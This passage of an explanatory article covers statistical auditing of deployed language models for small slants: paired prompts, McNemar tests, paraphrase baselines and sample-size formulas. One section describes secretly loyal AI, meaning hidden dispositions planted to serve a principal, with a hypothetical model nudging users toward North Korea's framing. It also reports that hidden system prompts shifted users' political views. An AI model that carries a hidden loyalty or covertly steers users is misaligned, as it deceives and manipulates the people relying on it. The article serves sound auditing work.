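# Statistical auditing of deployed language models for small systematic slants

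## What is a small slant, and why does it take statistics to find one?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. Statistical auditing means collecting many of a model's answers and testing whether, taken together, they favour one party, company, country or group over a comparable one. Auditors need many answers because the favouritism may amount to only a few in every hundred, and because a model's answers to the same question vary by chance.

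### How a model produces an answer

A language model learns how to answer through training; developers don't write its answers or the rules for composing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the model as a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network very large amounts of text and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text, so the weights come to reflect whatever patterns the text contained.

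A second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then adjust it according to which answers people prefer. Once the model is in use, the company offering it can put a system prompt, instructions the user usually never sees, before each user's message. Many chatbots also add web search results. The user's question is therefore only part of the text the model responds to.

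At each point in an answer, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This random selection, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. Operators can lower a setting called temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Even then, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, commercial services do not always give identical answers. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size changes with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

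The variation is large in practice. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google Search, three times each, usually a few hours apart. For each pair of answers to the same question, they calculated the share of all the products named that appeared in both, which averaged 18% for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. These figures are somewhat too low because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Still, ChatGPT's answers differed from one another about as much as they differed from AI Overviews' answers. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing brand recommendations, concludes that only the combined results of repeated queries can separate a pattern from random fluctuation.

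### What counts as a slant

A slant is a systematic difference in a model's outputs that favours one side, party, firm, country or group over a comparable one. Whoever gains from it is the beneficiary. A difference is systematic if it persists as answers accumulate instead of averaging out. The two sides must be comparable because recommending a reliable supplier over an unreliable one is not a slant.

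A reader can check a false statement on its own, but a model can be slanted even if every answer it gives is accurate. Errors that fall equally on both sides produce no slant. A refusal is visible in a single conversation, but it is evidence of a slant only if the model refuses more often for one side than for the other. An openly stated opinion differs from a slant because the reader can see it and discount it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT expressed a preference in the first person ("my pick would be...") in 79% of the answers in which it recommended products, against 7% for Gemini. This difference in phrasing doesn't show whether either model's picks lean towards one maker.

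A slant is naturally measured in percentage points. Suppose a purchasing manager asks a model to choose between two suppliers, A and B, that are equal in price, quality and delivery. An even-handed model should name each half the time. If this one names A 52% of the time, it has a slant of two percentage points.

No single conversation would reveal the slant. The manager gets a sensible recommendation of a good supplier, with true reasons. Asking ten times would hardly help, because an even-handed model names A six or more times in about 38% of such runs, and the slanted model does so in about 43%. Over a million conversations, however, the slanted model names A 520,000 times and B 480,000 times. Compared with an even split, 20,000 recommendations have moved from B to A.

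The two suppliers' shares are four points apart, not two. Both figures describe the same slant, so anyone comparing audits has to check which one each audit reports.

A million conversations about buying things is a realistic number. The largest published measurement of ChatGPT use, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite, found that roughly 2% of conversations in 2025 asked for product and service recommendations. At that rate, fifty million conversations contain a million such requests. Questions about any particular pair of suppliers are far rarer.

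### Where slants come from

The simplest origin of a slant is the training data. If that data mentions one firm more often or more warmly than an equally good rival, the model may reproduce the imbalance even if no one intended it. Web search can add another imbalance because, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, the sources available to an assistant depend partly on its maker's licensing deals with publishers.

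Post-training can introduce a slant that the original data did not produce. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, later revised to cover models from 2026) compares three families of models before and after post-training, using policy questions from a large survey of American voters. It ran each version ten times, with the answer options in both orders, and placed the results on the same left-to-right scale as the human respondents. On the 2022 survey, two of the three models started near the political centre and the third somewhat to the left of it. After post-training, all three were close to the average respondent who identified as a strong Democrat, a shift of 1.0 to 3.4 units on a scale from about -5 to +5. Three families is a small sample, but the direction was the same in every case. The comparison shows that the lean appeared or grew during post-training, but it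 gives no evidence that any developer intended it.

A provider can also instruct its model to favour someone. This takes only a sentence in the system prompt, which the provider can add or remove without retraining the model. Advertising offers a commercial motive, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. They did not report finding such an instruction, and the motive alone is not evidence that one exists.

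The last and most serious origin is a secret loyalty, which is a disposition that someone deliberately puts into a model, without disclosing it, to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal. The principal could be a foreign state, a company or an executive at the developer itself. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a research agenda from 2026, contrasts this with an overt loyalty, such as a directive in the developer's published specification for the model. Customers, journalists and governments can read such a directive and object to it, which is impossible with a loyalty that developers, auditors and users do not know about.

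The agenda sorts secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour, from only a specific signal, such as a password, to potentially any conversation. Action breadth concerns how far the attacker has fixed the model's behaviour in advance. A model with a narrow action space does one prepared thing, such as inserting a particular flaw into code, while one with a broad action space determines what would help the principal in the situation at hand.

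The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical case near the modest end, in which a model behaves normally on 99% of queries but nudges the user towards North Korea's framing when a conversation touches the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. It attributes catastrophic harm only to much more powerful models, which can train their own successors, out-argue the people overseeing them, or control machinery. An ordinary chatbot with a crude loyalty has none of these powers. The attacker may have taught it little more than a preference, and a chatbot without other tools can act on a preference only through its wording and recommendations. Strong favouritism would also attract complaints. A crude secret loyalty might therefore do no more than tilt answers, and from the outside that tilt could look exactly like one caused by lopsided training data.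 The same ambiguity arose when users caught xAI's Grok 4 consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, which the company called unintended behaviour.

### Whether slanted assistants change minds

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* also reports a randomised experiment on 1,523 people in the United States. Each participant considered four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, a computer randomly assigned the participant to one of six conditions. In four of these, the participant chatted for three minutes with a model that the researchers had already measured as relatively liberal or relatively conservative on the topic. Half of these models were unsteered, with instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The other half had instructions in a hidden system prompt to argue for their side. The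 fifth condition used a model instructed to present both sides, and the sixth had no conversation. Participants did not know which model they had or what its instructions were. They then recorded whether they supported or opposed the proposal, which gave 6,072 responses.

Steered models moved participants 10.6 percentage points further towards the model's side than unsteered models did. The average shift across all models, steered and unsteered, was 3.5 points. Unsteered models alone had no detectable effect, with an estimated shift of -0.2 points.

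The 3.5 points came entirely from the steered conversations, so they do not measure the influence of everyday chatbots. The zero for unsteered conversations also needs careful interpretation, because the lean that the researchers had measured with survey questions may hardly have appeared in them. They ended on the model's supposed side only 50% of the time, against 60% for steered ones. The experiment recorded opinions immediately after a single short conversation, so it cannot show what months of use would do, or how long the steered participants kept their new views.

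Earlier work also found that slanted models can steer people. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a neutral, liberal or conservative version of GPT-3.5, a now outdated model. Democrats who discussed a city budget with the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. People often moved even when the chatbot argued against their own party's position, but participants in the later, larger experiment moved less in that situation, so the question remains open. Slanted models can also influence people without arguing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants, in which people who wrote with slanted autocomplete suggestions afterwards expressed attitudes closer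 to the assistant's. The information scientist Mor Naaman told Science News that few people realise this is happening to them.

None of these experiments tested a tilt as small as two points. In the supplier case, however, nobody has to give up a conviction, and a buyer with no prior preference may take the name offered.

### The statistical vocabulary

An auditor who suspects the supplier model starts with the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the model names A and B equally often and any imbalance in its answers is luck. The auditor then runs probes, each consisting of one prompt and the model's answer to it. Suppose that 520 of 1,000 probes name A. That matches the true slant exactly, but an even-handed model would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so the auditor cannot reasonably rule out luck.

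A false positive is a finding of slant where none exists. Auditors decide beforehand what chance of a false positive to accept, usually 5%. That limit applies to each test separately, so an auditor who checks twenty pairs of firms should expect about one false positive if the model is even-handed on all of them.

Power is the probability that an audit detects a slant of a stated size if the slant exists. With 1,000 probes and the 5% limit, the power to detect our two-point slant is only about one in four, so a report of "no slant found" would be little evidence that the model has none. Researchers often aim for 80% power. Fisher and colleagues, for instance, chose their number of participants to have that chance of detecting a medium-to-small effect.

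A confidence interval shows how precisely an audit has measured the slant. If 520 of 1,000 answers name A, the usual 95% interval runs from about 49% to 55%. If the audit were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true figure. This interval includes 50%, so the result is consistent with no slant, but it also includes slants more than twice as large as the real one. If 5,200 of 10,000 answers named A, the interval would shrink to between 51% and 53%, and luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

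Intervals also show whether a null result is informative. Before the main data collection, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* registered the smallest effect that would count as meaningful. The interval for the unsteered models excluded effects of that size, so the paper could conclude that any influence was smaller than the threshold, which is a stronger claim than that no influence was found.

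All of this depends on knowing what an even-handed model would do. For two invented suppliers with identical descriptions, choosing each 50% of the time is an easy benchmark to defend, provided that the auditor alternates the order of the names. (One model in the comparison of post-training always chose the first answer, and the researchers had to drop it.) Real companies and parties differ in many ways that could justify different answers, so an auditor has no such obvious benchmark for them.

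## How does a paired-prompt audit work, and what should the difference be compared with?

A paired-prompt audit sends a model two prompts that are identical except for one feature, such as a person's name, a party or a firm, and compares the answers. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answer to either prompt, because an even-handed model should treat both versions alike. Economists originally developed the method to study employers.

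### From job applications to prompts

Employment records rarely show whether an employer discriminates, because employers see things about applicants that researchers don't. Some researchers therefore sent pairs of people, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) describes the weaknesses of this approach. Two people never match exactly, however carefully researchers choose and train them. The applicants also know the purpose of the study, which may affect how they behave in an interview. Because trained applicants are expensive, studies used only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could determine the result.

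Correspondence experiments send written applications instead of people. A few small British studies had done this since 1970. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 invented résumés in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually four for each advertisement, and assigned the names at random. In the final figures, published in 2004, 9.65% of the résumés with White-sounding names drew a callback, compared with 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Employers treated the two groups equally for 88% of the advertisements, mostly by calling nobody. The evidence of discrimination is the imbalance in the rest, where employers favoured White applicants for 8.4% of all advertisements and Black applicants for 3.5%.

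Later experiments were much larger and found smaller gaps. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. About 24% of all applications got a response, and a Black name reduced the chance of one by 2.1 percentage points, a difference too small for any single applicant to notice.

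Language models are easier to test than employers because an auditor can ask the same model thousands of questions in a day. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, an early audit that went beyond hiring, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to help write 70 scenarios. In each one, someone has to make a yes-or-no decision about a person, for instance about financing or housing. Each scenario had gaps for the person's age, gender and race. Nine ages, three genders and five racial groups make 135 profiles, so the 70 scenarios produced 9,450 prompts. One version of the prompts stated the attributes outright, while another used names to suggest race and gender.

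Tamkin and colleagues compared the model's tendency to answer "yes" for each profile with its tendency for a white 60-year-old man. Claude 2.0, a model that Anthropic released in 2023, was more favourable to women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less favourable to the oldest people. The researchers also rewrote the scenarios in other styles to check that the pattern did not depend on one wording. This check does not show how much a change of wording alone would have altered the answers.

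### The steps of an audit

An auditor first chooses which feature will differ between the paired prompts, and that feature can be hard to isolate. A name may suggest a person's race, but it may also suggest age, social class or region. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were far more common in one racial group than the other in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not perceive that way. Stating the attribute outright removes the ambiguity, although users rarely write prompts like that.

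Next, the auditor writes the pairs, keeping everything else the same. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took about 6,000 real job postings and built four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Gao and colleagues criticise an earlier audit for using real résumés that also differed in education and experience, which made any effect of race hard to separate from the effect of qualifications.

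The auditor also has to decide whether to show the model both suppliers in one prompt or one at a time. Asking the model to choose between the two resembles a real purchase, but the auditor must alternate which supplier comes first, since some models lean towards the first option. Separate prompts, each asking whether to shortlist one supplier, avoid that problem, but the model can then say yes to both, and a weak preference may not show.

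One pair of names and one template are rarely enough, because a model might react to something peculiar to a single name or to a phrase in the template that happens to suit one side. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, uses 30 names, five for each combination of race and gender, so that no single name determines a result. It also keeps the surname the same within a racial group where possible, so that only the first name signals gender. According to its documentation, there is only partial evidence that the names signal the intended race and gender. Gao and colleagues drew names from long lists but used the same instructions throughout, so their results apply most directly to that wording.

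Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and recorded one answer per prompt. This reduces random variation, but it can hide a preference. If changing the name lowers the probability of a "yes" answer from 90% to 80%, the most probable answer is still "yes" both times. Users of a chatbot with a higher temperature would get more refusals. An auditor who wants to measure what users experience should therefore use the product's ordinary settings and collect several answers to each prompt.

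The answer format also matters. "Yes" and "no" are easy to count, but free text needs a grader, a person or model that scores it. Even simple formats can produce different results. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran ran a preregistered replication, with the analysis fixed in advance, on hiring, lending and medical triage applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Asking the model to rate applicants instead of ranking them changed the results about as much as changing the names did. An auditor who tries both formats and reports only the more striking result could easily claim a slant that isn't there.

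### Testing the pairs

Suppose the auditor asks about the two suppliers in separate prompts, 1,000 times each, and gives the same details for both. The model can recommend shortlisting both suppliers, neither, or only one.

| | B shortlisted | B not shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| A shortlisted | 430 pairs | 70 pairs |
| A not shortlisted | 50 pairs | 450 pairs |

Of 1,000 pairs, the model shortlists A in 500 and B in 480, a gap of two percentage points. It treats both suppliers alike in 880 pairs, so all the evidence about the direction of any slant comes from the 120 discordant pairs, in which it shortlists only one supplier.

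McNemar's test uses only those pairs. If the model is even-handed, each discordant pair is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. With b pairs favouring A and c favouring B, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (70 − 50) / √120 ≈ 1.83.

An even-handed model would produce an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07), just above the usual 5% limit. Some auditors apply a small correction because the number of pairs is always a whole number, which raises p to about 0.08. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the audit has ruled out neither an even-handed model nor a gap twice as large as the one observed.

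If the auditor collects 4,000 pairs and the proportions stay the same, 280 pairs favour A and 200 favour B, which gives z ≈ 3.65 and p ≈ 0.0003. The gap is still two points, but chance is now a poor explanation for it. The number of pairs an audit needs depends on both the size of the gap and the share of pairs that are discordant.

Pairing makes the test considerably more sensitive. If the auditor treated the first 1,000 answers about A and the 1,000 about B as unrelated samples, z would be only about 0.9. Most of the variation in that comparison comes from the scenarios, because some purchases call for a longer shortlist than others. Comparing answers within a pair removes this variation, because both suppliers get the same scenario.

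Gao and colleagues ran McNemar's test on 24,024 pairs for each of 14 models. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. This gap of 2.12 percentage points is far larger than chance could explain. It is almost the same as the gap among human employers in Kline and colleagues' main estimate, which is 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues call the model's gap larger than the human one, but they use a figure of 1.6 points for employers.

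Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Testing 14 models raises the chance of a false positive, so a Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by 14, to about 0.36%. Seven of the nine gaps passed that stricter threshold. Four pairs shared each job posting, so their results were not fully independent, but an analysis that treated each posting as a single observation supported the same conclusions.

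### Why a change in the answer is not enough

Many audits report the flip rate, a simpler figure than the gap that measures how often the answer changes when the feature changes. The flip rate is easy to misread because models also change their answers when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that auditors should compare the flip rate with a paraphrase baseline, which is how much the output changes after such rewording.

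An auditor cannot change a patient's gender in a prompt without changing the text. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the information about the patient and the sequence of tokens the model processes, and the auditor observes the combined effect. A paraphrase changes only the text, so it gives an estimate of how much the model's output should change when gender is irrelevant.

The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase and the edit under test are of similar size. Yang and colleagues found that the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens to 14% when they changed 60%. They therefore had a language model write paraphrases that changed about as many tokens as the edit did. In one example, a gender swap altered a single token in a patient's description of pain after sneezing, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly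 intense".

In a test on 919 medical exam questions for which the patient's gender should not matter, swapping the gender changed an 8-billion-parameter model's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing changed it 14.1% of the time, and the difference was well within the range of chance (p ≈ 0.27). Without the paraphrase baseline, the first figure would have looked like serious gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often, 7.4% of the time for gender swaps and 6.0% for paraphrases, but this difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). The larger model's answers therefore did seem to depend on gender, though the effect beyond that of rewording was 1.4 percentage points.

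Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient descriptions whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. They tested the effects of swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. They combined these four edits with three yes-or-no questions about care, two models and five measures of change, giving 120 tests. Only five tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing did. All five involved colourful language in the smaller model, and none involved gender.

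Asking the unchanged prompt several times is an easier comparison to run, but it is also easier for an edit to exceed. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers by more than repeated sampling did. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of comparison may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, repeats measure only the randomness in how a model produces an answer, not how its answers change with new wording.

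To check that a method this strict could still detect a real effect, Yang and colleagues tested it on a question with an obvious answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped 87% of the time in the smaller Llama model and 96% in the larger one, far above the paraphrase baseline. As expected, adding one year to the patient's age had almost no effect on answers to the same question.

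They also applied the method to the 70 scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues, this time with two Llama 3.1 models. The results are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". An increase of one unit raises a 50% probability to 73%, or a 90% probability to 96%. Describing the person as Black raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, relative to the white 60-year-old man. The overall pattern was similar to the one in Claude 2.0, but none of the 14 contrasts in gender, race or age produced a significantly larger change than a paraphrase of the same length.

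This does not refute the original findings, since Claude 2.0 was not among the models tested. It also leaves open whether the Llama models are slanted, because the test compared how far the answers moved after a profile change and after a paraphrase, ignoring direction. A profile change can move answers no further than a paraphrase does and still push them consistently towards "yes", while the paraphrase pushes some up and others down. An average shift of 1.00 towards one group could therefore be a real slant, even though the test found nothing unusual about the amount of change.

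Yang and colleagues found a slant of roughly this kind in another dataset. They gave two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked which profession each person had. Changing a biography from male to female reduced the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, too consistently for chance to be a plausible explanation. But in the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. The models usually gave one profession such a high probability that a half-unit shift did not change the answer. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess of flips over paraphrasing was no longer statistically significant, but the shift away from "professor" was still clear.

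The same push could matter more when a model is undecided. Half a unit would move a 50% probability to 62%, and a choice between two equally good suppliers is close to 50% by construction. A low flip rate on easy questions is therefore weak evidence of even-handedness on difficult ones, although the biographies don't show that the push would be equally strong on difficult questions.

Yang and colleagues caution that a null result does not rule out a real effect. A paraphrase may change the meaning, particularly in medicine, where a small change of wording can make a symptom sound more serious. If some do, the baseline is too high and real effects will fail to exceed it. The datasets were also small. With 100 patient descriptions, one changed answer moves the flip rate by a percentage point, so the MedPerturb tests had little chance of detecting a slant of one or two points. Yang and colleagues'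 most sensitive measures also require the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. An auditor with black-box access, who can only send prompts and read answers, would have to estimate those probabilities by asking each question many times.

### Signed and unsigned differences

A signed difference shows which side gained, while an unsigned difference shows only that the output changed. In the supplier example, the 120 discordant pairs give an unsigned flip rate of 12%. Of those pairs, 70 favour A and 50 favour B, so the signed gap is only two percentage points. Random variation affects these two figures very differently.

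To see why, suppose that the model rates each supplier from 0 to 100. In each pair, the difference between the ratings is

d = s + e,

where s is the slant and e is random variation, equally likely to favour either side. Let e have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the auditor averages d with its sign, positive and negative values of e tend to cancel, and the average approaches s. With 400 pairs, its standard error is about 0.5 points, so a slant of two points stands out clearly.

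If the auditor drops the signs and averages the size of each difference, positive and negative differences no longer cancel. With normally distributed variation, the average is about 8.0 points when there is no slant, and a two-point slant raises it only to about 8.1. More pairs would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it down to zero. An unsigned measure therefore needs a baseline, and it can hide a small slant.

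In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, for example, Llama-3.1-8B had 3,643 discordant pairs out of 24,024, a flip rate of 15%. Its signed gap was only 3.0 points, because the model favoured the Black-sounding name in roughly 2,180 pairs and the White-sounding name in roughly 1,460. Using the flip rate alone to measure the slant would overstate it about fivefold.

Rewording can still skew a signed average, because variation cancels only if it has no preferred direction. Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, and compared its average probability of refusing treatment for patients from different groups. After correction, 5 of the 28 comparisons between groups were significant. So were 18 of the 28 comparisons between an original text and its paraphrase, although a paraphrase should not affect who gets pain relief. A good paired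 design reduces this problem by using every wording for both sides. If a phrase makes the model more generous to everyone, the increase affects both suppliers and disappears from the difference between them.

A particular name is harder to deal with because it appears on only one side of each comparison. Suppose an auditor calls the two invented suppliers Northgate and Halden in every prompt, and the model associates "Northgate" with reliability. That association would bias every pair in the same direction. Sending another 10,000 prompts would only make the auditor more certain of an effect unrelated to the suppliers' nationality, size or whatever else the audit is meant to test.

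Human employers seem to respond similarly to different names from the same group. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and gender and could not detect any differences between names within a group. That result may not carry over to language models, because some names are a single token in a model's vocabulary, while the software splits others into fragments. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examines this difference with 200 pairs of names, each pairing a single-token name with a fragmented one that has the same racial and gender associations and is matched for frequency and length. A hiring audit could likewise swap names within a group as well as between groups. If two White-sounding names produce as large a gap as a White-sounding and a Black-sounding one, the auditor has little reason to attribute the second gap to race.

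When the firms are invented, the auditor should use many names and give each one to both sides equally often. The analysis should also treat the name, and not just the prompt, as a unit, because a thousand answers about one pair of names are strong evidence about those two names but very little evidence about any others.

An average difference of zero can also hide opposite slants. Kline and colleagues found almost no overall difference in how companies treated men and women, but the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies because some favoured men and others favoured women. Similarly, a model could favour supplier A for heavy machinery and supplier B for office equipment. These slants could cancel out in the overall average, so an auditor who suspects such a split has to analyse the topics separately.

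Differences without a consistent direction can still harm people. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Every summary ended with a sentence on how well the applicant suited the job. Two of the four models then scored the applicants from 1 to 10.

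The judges favoured some racial groups over others when they read the full résumés. When they read only the final sentence of a summary, the differences between groups disappeared or became negligible. But individual scores became less stable, which a test of group averages would not have detected. The share of résumés whose scores differed by two points or more across the eight names rose from 5% to 14% for one judge and from 8% to 21% for the other.

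Nghiem and colleagues also ran each prompt twice with the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the tone of the final sentence, rerunning the prompt with the original name also changed it greatly. Most of the large changes thus occurred where the model's output was unstable even without a change of name. This instability is not a slant, because it doesn't consistently favor any group, but an applicant who loses an interview because of it still has good reason to object.

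### When a difference is justified

A signed gap that survives all these checks shows that the model treats the two sides differently, but not whether it should. Yang and colleagues describe their method as a test of sensitivity, not of appropriateness. They removed medical questions about conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, where ignoring the patient's gender would be a mistake.

Kline and colleagues explain that an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race violates the US Civil Rights Act, whatever the motive. They expect courts to treat a claim that one group is more productive on average as a pretext. An auditor of hiring decisions can therefore use equal treatment as the benchmark without first comparing the groups.

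Researchers still disagree about whether developers should correct gaps that favour groups which have historically faced discrimination. Tamkin and colleagues treat the question as a continuing debate, while Gao and colleagues argue that a screening tool fails the basic requirement of equal treatment if it favours either group.

A model need not always treat companies, parties or countries equally, since it may rightly prefer the more reliable supplier. The auditor can state the relevant facts in the prompt and make them equal, but a stronger test also swaps them. For example, supplier A delivers 98% of orders on time and supplier B delivers 90% in half of the pairs, and the figures are swapped in the other half. Suppose the model recommends A in 95% of cases when A has the better record, but recommends B in only 89% when B does. The delivery record cannot explain the six-point difference,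 because each supplier had the better record equally often.

The model may still be relying on other information about the real firms, such as a recent product recall. Using invented names prevents this, but an audit that uses only invented names cannot detect a secret loyalty to a real company, because that company is not in the test. An auditor looking for such a loyalty has to use the company's real name, list the facts that might justify a preference and decide before seeing the results which of those facts should count.

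For political subjects, the choice of question can avoid part of the problem. A model should give different answers when asked whether the press is free in Norway and in North Korea, so the difference is not evidence of a slant. Asking for the strongest case for each of two opposing policies is a fairer comparison, and Anthropic's political pairs follow a similar principle. The facts may support one policy better than the other, but the model should be equally willing to help with both requests and make each case with equal care.

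## How many probes does it take to detect a slant of a given size?

The number of probes an audit needs is inversely proportional to the square of the slant, so detecting a slant half as large takes four times as many probes. A gap of ten percentage points can be detected with a few hundred probes on each side, while a gap of a tenth of a point can take millions. Pairing the prompts reduces the number needed, often by a factor of three or more, while repeating the same few prompts increases it.

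### From a gap to a sample size

Suppose the auditor asks about suppliers A and B in separate, unpaired prompts, n times each, and the model shortlists each about half the time. Each set of n probes is an arm. A yes-or-no answer that is "yes" with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%. The average of n independent answers therefore has a variance of 0.25/n. The gap between the two arms' averages has a variance of 0.5/n, because the two variances add. The standard error of the gap, its typical random error, is √(0.5/n).

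With a 5% significance level, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors before the auditor can report a slant. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. To succeed 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.80 in all. Setting the gap δ equal to 2.80 × √(0.5/n) and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / δ² ≈ 3.92 / δ² probes per arm,

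with δ as a decimal, so that two points is 0.02. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for comparing two language models on the same test. The 0.5 becomes the variance of whatever difference the researcher is measuring, and the rest stays the same.

| True gap | Probes per arm | Both arms together | Pairs needed if 10% are discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | 784 | – |
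| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 | 314 |
| 2 points | 9,811 | 19,622 | 1,962 |
| 1 point | 39,244 | 78,488 | 7,849 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million | 7.8 million | 785,000 |

If each prompt asks the model to choose between A and B, there is only one arm, and the auditor tests whether A's share differs from 50%. This test takes 1.96/δ² probes, where δ is now the distance from 50%. (This 1.96 matches the one above by coincidence.) Detecting the slant in the model that names A 52% of the time takes about 4,900 probes, roughly five times the 1,000 that gave the auditor a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

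An auditor who considers a missed slant worse than a false alarm may want more than 80% power. With the same number of probes, the smallest detectable shift is 1.16 times as large at 90% power as at 80%, and 1.29 times as large at 95% (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). To keep the detectable shift the same, the auditor needs about a third more probes for 90% power and two thirds more for 95%.

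The figures also depend on how often the model says "yes". At 95%, the variance of an answer is less than a fifth of its value at 50%. Kaplan's study, which measured how retraining changes a model's behaviour, used thirty questions, each in six wordings. The smallest shift it could detect was about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, and roughly 6.5 to 11 points in models that gave it about 85% or 63% of the time. Variance is highest at 50%, so a slight preference is hardest to measure when two suppliers are evenly matched, which is also when it is most likely to decide who gets the order.

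### What pairing saves

In a paired audit, each pair contributes a difference of +1 if only A is shortlisted, −1 if only B is, and 0 if the model treats them alike. When the gap is small, the variance of that difference is almost exactly the share of discordant pairs, D. The number of pairs needed is therefore

pairs ≈ 7.85 × D / δ².

For a two-point gap with 10% discordant pairs, this comes to about 1,960 pairs, or 3,900 probes, a fifth of what the unpaired audit needs. If the two answers in a pair were independent and each was "yes" half the time, D would be 50% and the formula would give 3.92/δ² again, so pairing would not reduce the number of probes.

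The earlier example of 1,000 pairs had 12% discordant pairs and a true gap of two percentage points. Detecting that gap with 80% power would have taken about 2,350 pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the power was only about 45%, so the inconclusive p-value of 0.07 is unsurprising.

The auditor has to guess D, the share of discordant pairs, before starting, and past audits give a reasonable range. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the share was about 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 15% for Llama-3.1-8B. When Yang and colleagues swapped genders in medical exam questions, a DeepSeek-R1 model changed its answers about 15% of the time. At these shares, detecting a two-point gap takes about 1,100 to 3,000 pairs. The 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues used for each model were enough to detect gaps of about 0.4 to 0.7 points, if the pairs were independent. An audit with a few hundred pairs has little chance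 of detecting gaps that small.

### Why repeats cannot replace new prompts

All these formulas assume that each answer is independent of the others, which isn't true of several answers to the same prompt. If some detail of a scenario happens to favour A, it will favour A every time the auditor sends that scenario. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this dependence. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts, as opposed to differences between answers to one prompt. If the auditor sends each prompt m times, the number of probes needed grows by the design effect:

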